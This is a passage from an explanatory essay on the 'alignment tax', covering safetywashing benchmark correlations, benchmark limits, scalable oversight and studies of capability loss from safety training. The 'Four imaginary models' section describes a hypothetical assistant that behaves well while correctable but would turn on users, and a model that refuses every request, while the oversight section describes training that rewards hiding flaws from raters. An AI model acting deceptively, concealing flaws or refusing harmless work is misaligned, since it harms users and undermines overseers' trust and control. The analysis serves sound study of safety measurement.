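Researchers could try to support the second line with tests of safety itself, but many of these tests measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ordinary capability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, giving more weight to the tests that best separated strong models from weak ones. The paper then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score is meant to indicate a safer model.

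| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answering well in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving the answer that users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
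| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity questions | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so several of the "safety" tests measure capability about as well as the capability tests do. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability. They warned that companies could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

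GPQA and QuALITY are on the list because researchers have used them to test ways of supervising an AI that knows more than its supervisors. In the experiments on training reasoning models to refuse, GPQA was one of the benchmarks on which safety training lowered scores. One paper can therefore count a test as a safety benchmark while another uses it to measure the abilities lost to safety training.

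MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure the kind of alignment that preference training aims for. If they mostly measure ability, a low or negative tax is less impressive, because saying that alignment improved without any loss of ability is then close to saying that ability improved without any loss of ability.

Test scores that rise together from weak models to strong ones can still move in opposite directions when a developer trains a single model. As Zhu and colleagues strengthened Qwen2.5-7B's preference training, the model won many more comparisons on Arena-Hard, another test of preferred answers, but its score in school mathematics fell by almost 17 points.

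A reader made a related objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the same team's summary of its findings. More capable models tend to be newer and have probably had more safety training, so the correlations may reflect how companies happened to develop AI. If companies began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the large negative correlation for biosecurity could turn positive. Researchers could also change a correlation by choosing which models to include. A member of the team agreed that the correlations depend on the set of models and don't establish a cause, but called them a practical starting point for identifying which safety problems will remain as models improve.

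Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found much the same problem with 53 models and a wider set of 56 benchmarks, 48 of them usable. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, where more capable models did worse. Tests that claimed to measure the same safety concept often disagreed about which models were best. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024, which makes it less likely that Ren's team had just tested an unusual generation of models.

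One of their examples is BBQ, a test of bias with questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't show which. Desai and colleagues found that this score matched scores on reasoning tests better than those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

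Even a good safety test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only known risks specified in advance. Just two looked for entirely unforeseen behavior. Most reduced safety to a rate of passes and failures, which is a poor measure of harm. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Real users make hateful requests more often, and the reviewers estimated that the model would comply with about six times as many of them as requests about self-harm.

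### Four imaginary models

Suppose a base model scores 70 on a set of general tests, and four companies turn it into four different products:

| Model | Score | Benchmark tax | Would it be safe with much more power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant that people can trust | 69 | 1 | Yes |
| An assistant that would turn on its users if it could get away with it | 69 | 1 | No |
| An assistant that learned only to be helpful | 70 | 0 | No |
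| A model that refuses every request | 0 | 70 | Perhaps, but nobody would want it |

The first two assistants have the same tax, and a buyer couldn't tell them apart by their scores. The untrustworthy one gains nothing by failing a reading test, and it has reason to behave well for as long as people can still correct it. Other methods might expose it, such as examining its internal workings or giving it a fake opportunity to misbehave. Those methods take time and skilled staff, which count toward the alignment tax when the term means the cost of safety. That part of the tax could be far larger than the one point each assistant lost.

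An assistant can have an alignment tax of zero even if its developers did nothing about safety. The helpful assistant has no tax, but it also has no safeguards and would help a user plan a robbery. It would still count as aligned if alignment meant task reliability, and it could do very well on a preference test whose raters rewarded only helpfulness.

The model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for turning down dangerous requests. Its enormous tax doesn't show that safety requires giving up much performance, because the first assistant is just as safe and loses only 1 point. Milder versions of this model exist. Desai and colleagues found that the models best at refusing harmful requests tended to be worst at answering harmless ones that looked harmful. Those needless refusals make the models less useful to customers, but they come from clumsy training, and better methods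 can reduce them.

Testing the argument on invented models is fair, even if one of them hides its intentions. The argument was supposed to show that aligning an AI requires little sacrifice, so it has to rule out the possibility that a method requiring little sacrifice produced the second assistant, and test scores can't rule that out.

### When people can no longer check the work

Even if today's assistants were all like the first one, their low tax might not last. RLHF depends on people who can tell which of two answers is better. A contractor can do this for a short explanation of the moon landing, but when comparing two designs for a new power grid, the contractor may prefer the one that looks better and overlook a dangerous flaw. Training would then reward the model for making flaws hard to see.

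Leike wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that "at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques." He did not count the search for a longer-lasting method toward the tax on today's models, so his figure for InstructGPT leaves out what could be the most expensive part of making advanced AI safe.

A result for present models therefore isn't, by itself, evidence about models whose work people can't check. The trend with size is a little more informative, because larger models seem to forget less, and Christiano's criterion was that alignment should take a smaller share of resources as AI improves. But the trend comes from methods that Leike expects to fail. If developers have to replace them, the new methods could cost much more or less.

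Some difficult work is easy to check. A program can verify a long mathematical proof line by line, even if no person could follow all of it, and developers can use that program in place of a human judge. No such program exists for a company's business strategy or an AI's plan to make its successor safe. The problem of scale is most serious for work like this, and general benchmarks contain very little of it because a benchmark needs answers that somebody can mark.

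### A large loss does not prove that safety is expensive

A large benchmark loss after safety training isn't necessarily the cost of safety either, because other kinds of training can cause losses just as large. Huang and colleagues found that safety training lowered the scores of reasoning models, and they treated the lost reasoning as the cost of making the models safe.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained ordinary assistants to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. After each kind of training, they measured the average change on other tasks, including mathematics and two tests of safety. They used either SFT on answers from a larger model or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

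| Skill trained | SFT: gain in that skill | SFT: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Llama lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks when it learned arithmetic puzzles from another model's answers. This was more than the worst loss that Huang and colleagues reported, though the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Reinforcement learning taught the same puzzles better with no loss, so learning arithmetic doesn't inherently damage a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues remark that researchers have called this sort of damage an "alignment tax", but the term fits poorly here because the model was being trained in arithmetic.

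Chen and colleagues traced the difference to who wrote the training text. During reinforcement learning, a model practices on answers it has just produced, so training mostly adjusts things it already does. With SFT, it has to imitate text it would not have written. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference in most cases, so the penalty was not the main reason reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. When the researchers gave a model a fresh set of its own correct answers at the start of each round of SFT, it forgot far less. A single set from before training was not enough. RLHF can still do harm, as it did with InstructGPT, which lost many points. Chen and colleagues rewarded answers that a program could check, while OpenAI used a reward model that imitated human preferences.

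A safety experiment supports the same explanation. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers had a reasoning model, s1.1-7B, rephrase existing safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8 on reasoning tests and 38.3 on safety tests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, model's own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, model's own wording |
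|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

With DirectRefusal, rewording prevented 30.2 of the 39.3 points of lost reasoning but lowered safety by 3.2 points. With R1-ACT, it prevented more than half of the loss without lowering safety on these tests. In both cases, most of the tax came from how the examples were written. DirectRefusal repeats the same few sentences of "thinking" every time, so rewording also added variety, which may explain part of the improvement. With STAR-1, however, rewording recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Something else caused the rest, possibly safety itself.

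Two other papers go beyond rewording. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model toward refusing and has it write its own safety examples. This made a very small model safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that even these examples can cause a loss because they are fixed before training starts. It proposes correcting the model on what it writes during training. Its argument fits what Chen and colleagues found about single sets of answers.

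*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "alignment tax" for cases where a model still has knowledge but no longer uses it readily, and "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where training has destroyed the knowledge. It suggests checking how well the model still predicts its old training text. If it predicts the text as well as before while its test scores fall, the knowledge is probably still there. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but it is hard to apply neatly. Harmon and colleagues point out that what looks like forgetting may only be a failure to bring out what a model knows, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which a little retraining revived abilities that had seemed lost.

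A fair estimate of what safety costs would need a comparison that most studies leave out. Suppose a model scores 70 before training and 62 after training on 1,000 safety examples. Another copy of it scores 64 after training on 1,000 harmless examples of the same length and style, such as recipes. Then:

loss from any training of this kind = 70 − 64 = 6

extra loss from safety = 64 − 62 = 2

For now, a developer who uses this method is still 8 points behind a rival who ignores safety, because the rival can skip the extra training instead of doing it on recipes. But 6 of those points come from a poor method, and a better one might avoid that loss without making the model any less safe.

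### The case that the old meaning survived

There is a good case that researchers who measure benchmark losses made a vague idea useful, and it would be unfair to blame them for what careless readers conclude from their figures. Yudkowsky's 50% was a guess, and Christiano's ideal competitor was hypothetical. Another laboratory can check a measured fall from 57.8 to 18.5 and try to reduce it. Without such figures, nobody could have found out that a change of wording would recover most of the loss. Researchers have repeatedly reduced the tax they could measure, which is strong evidence that measuring it is useful.

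The new usage also began with the old concern that a high tax would give companies more reason to leave their models unaligned, which is why OpenAI and Leike both wanted a low one. The early papers clearly show this concern. There is weaker evidence of it in later work that treats the tax as a problem of forgetting, sometimes in experiments unrelated to safety, and a student could learn the term from those papers without learning why a lower score was supposed to be dangerous.

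A defender could rightly add that lost performance was always part of the cost, so measuring it is a reasonable place to start. But a small loss doesn't show that the total cost is small. If lost performance costs a company $1 million, the total could still be $500 million once it has paid for research, testing and delay, and the delays of 2026 didn't show up in any model's score. A large loss would be more informative. If safety caused it and no better method could avoid it, the total would be at least that large, unless safety brought the company some benefit in return.

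Fine-tuning could have ruined the abilities that made language models valuable, which would have given companies a strong reason to avoid it. The small loss removes that obstacle to safer products, but it leaves open whether the same products would be safe if they were much more capable.

The broad meaning is still in use. LessWrong's entry, last edited in December 2024, uses it and warns that the word "tax" can mislead people into thinking only of money. Its further reading includes Leike's three taxes and Cotton-Barratt's work on how the tax changes as AI improves. Writers on governance, such as Jensen and colleagues, also kept the broad meaning after machine-learning papers had adopted the narrow one. Because the term now has both meanings, it is easy to mistake a small benchmark loss for a small overall cost of safety. Huang and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean a loss of reasoning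 ability, while Cotton-Barratt uses it to mean the ratio of spending on safety to spending on capability.
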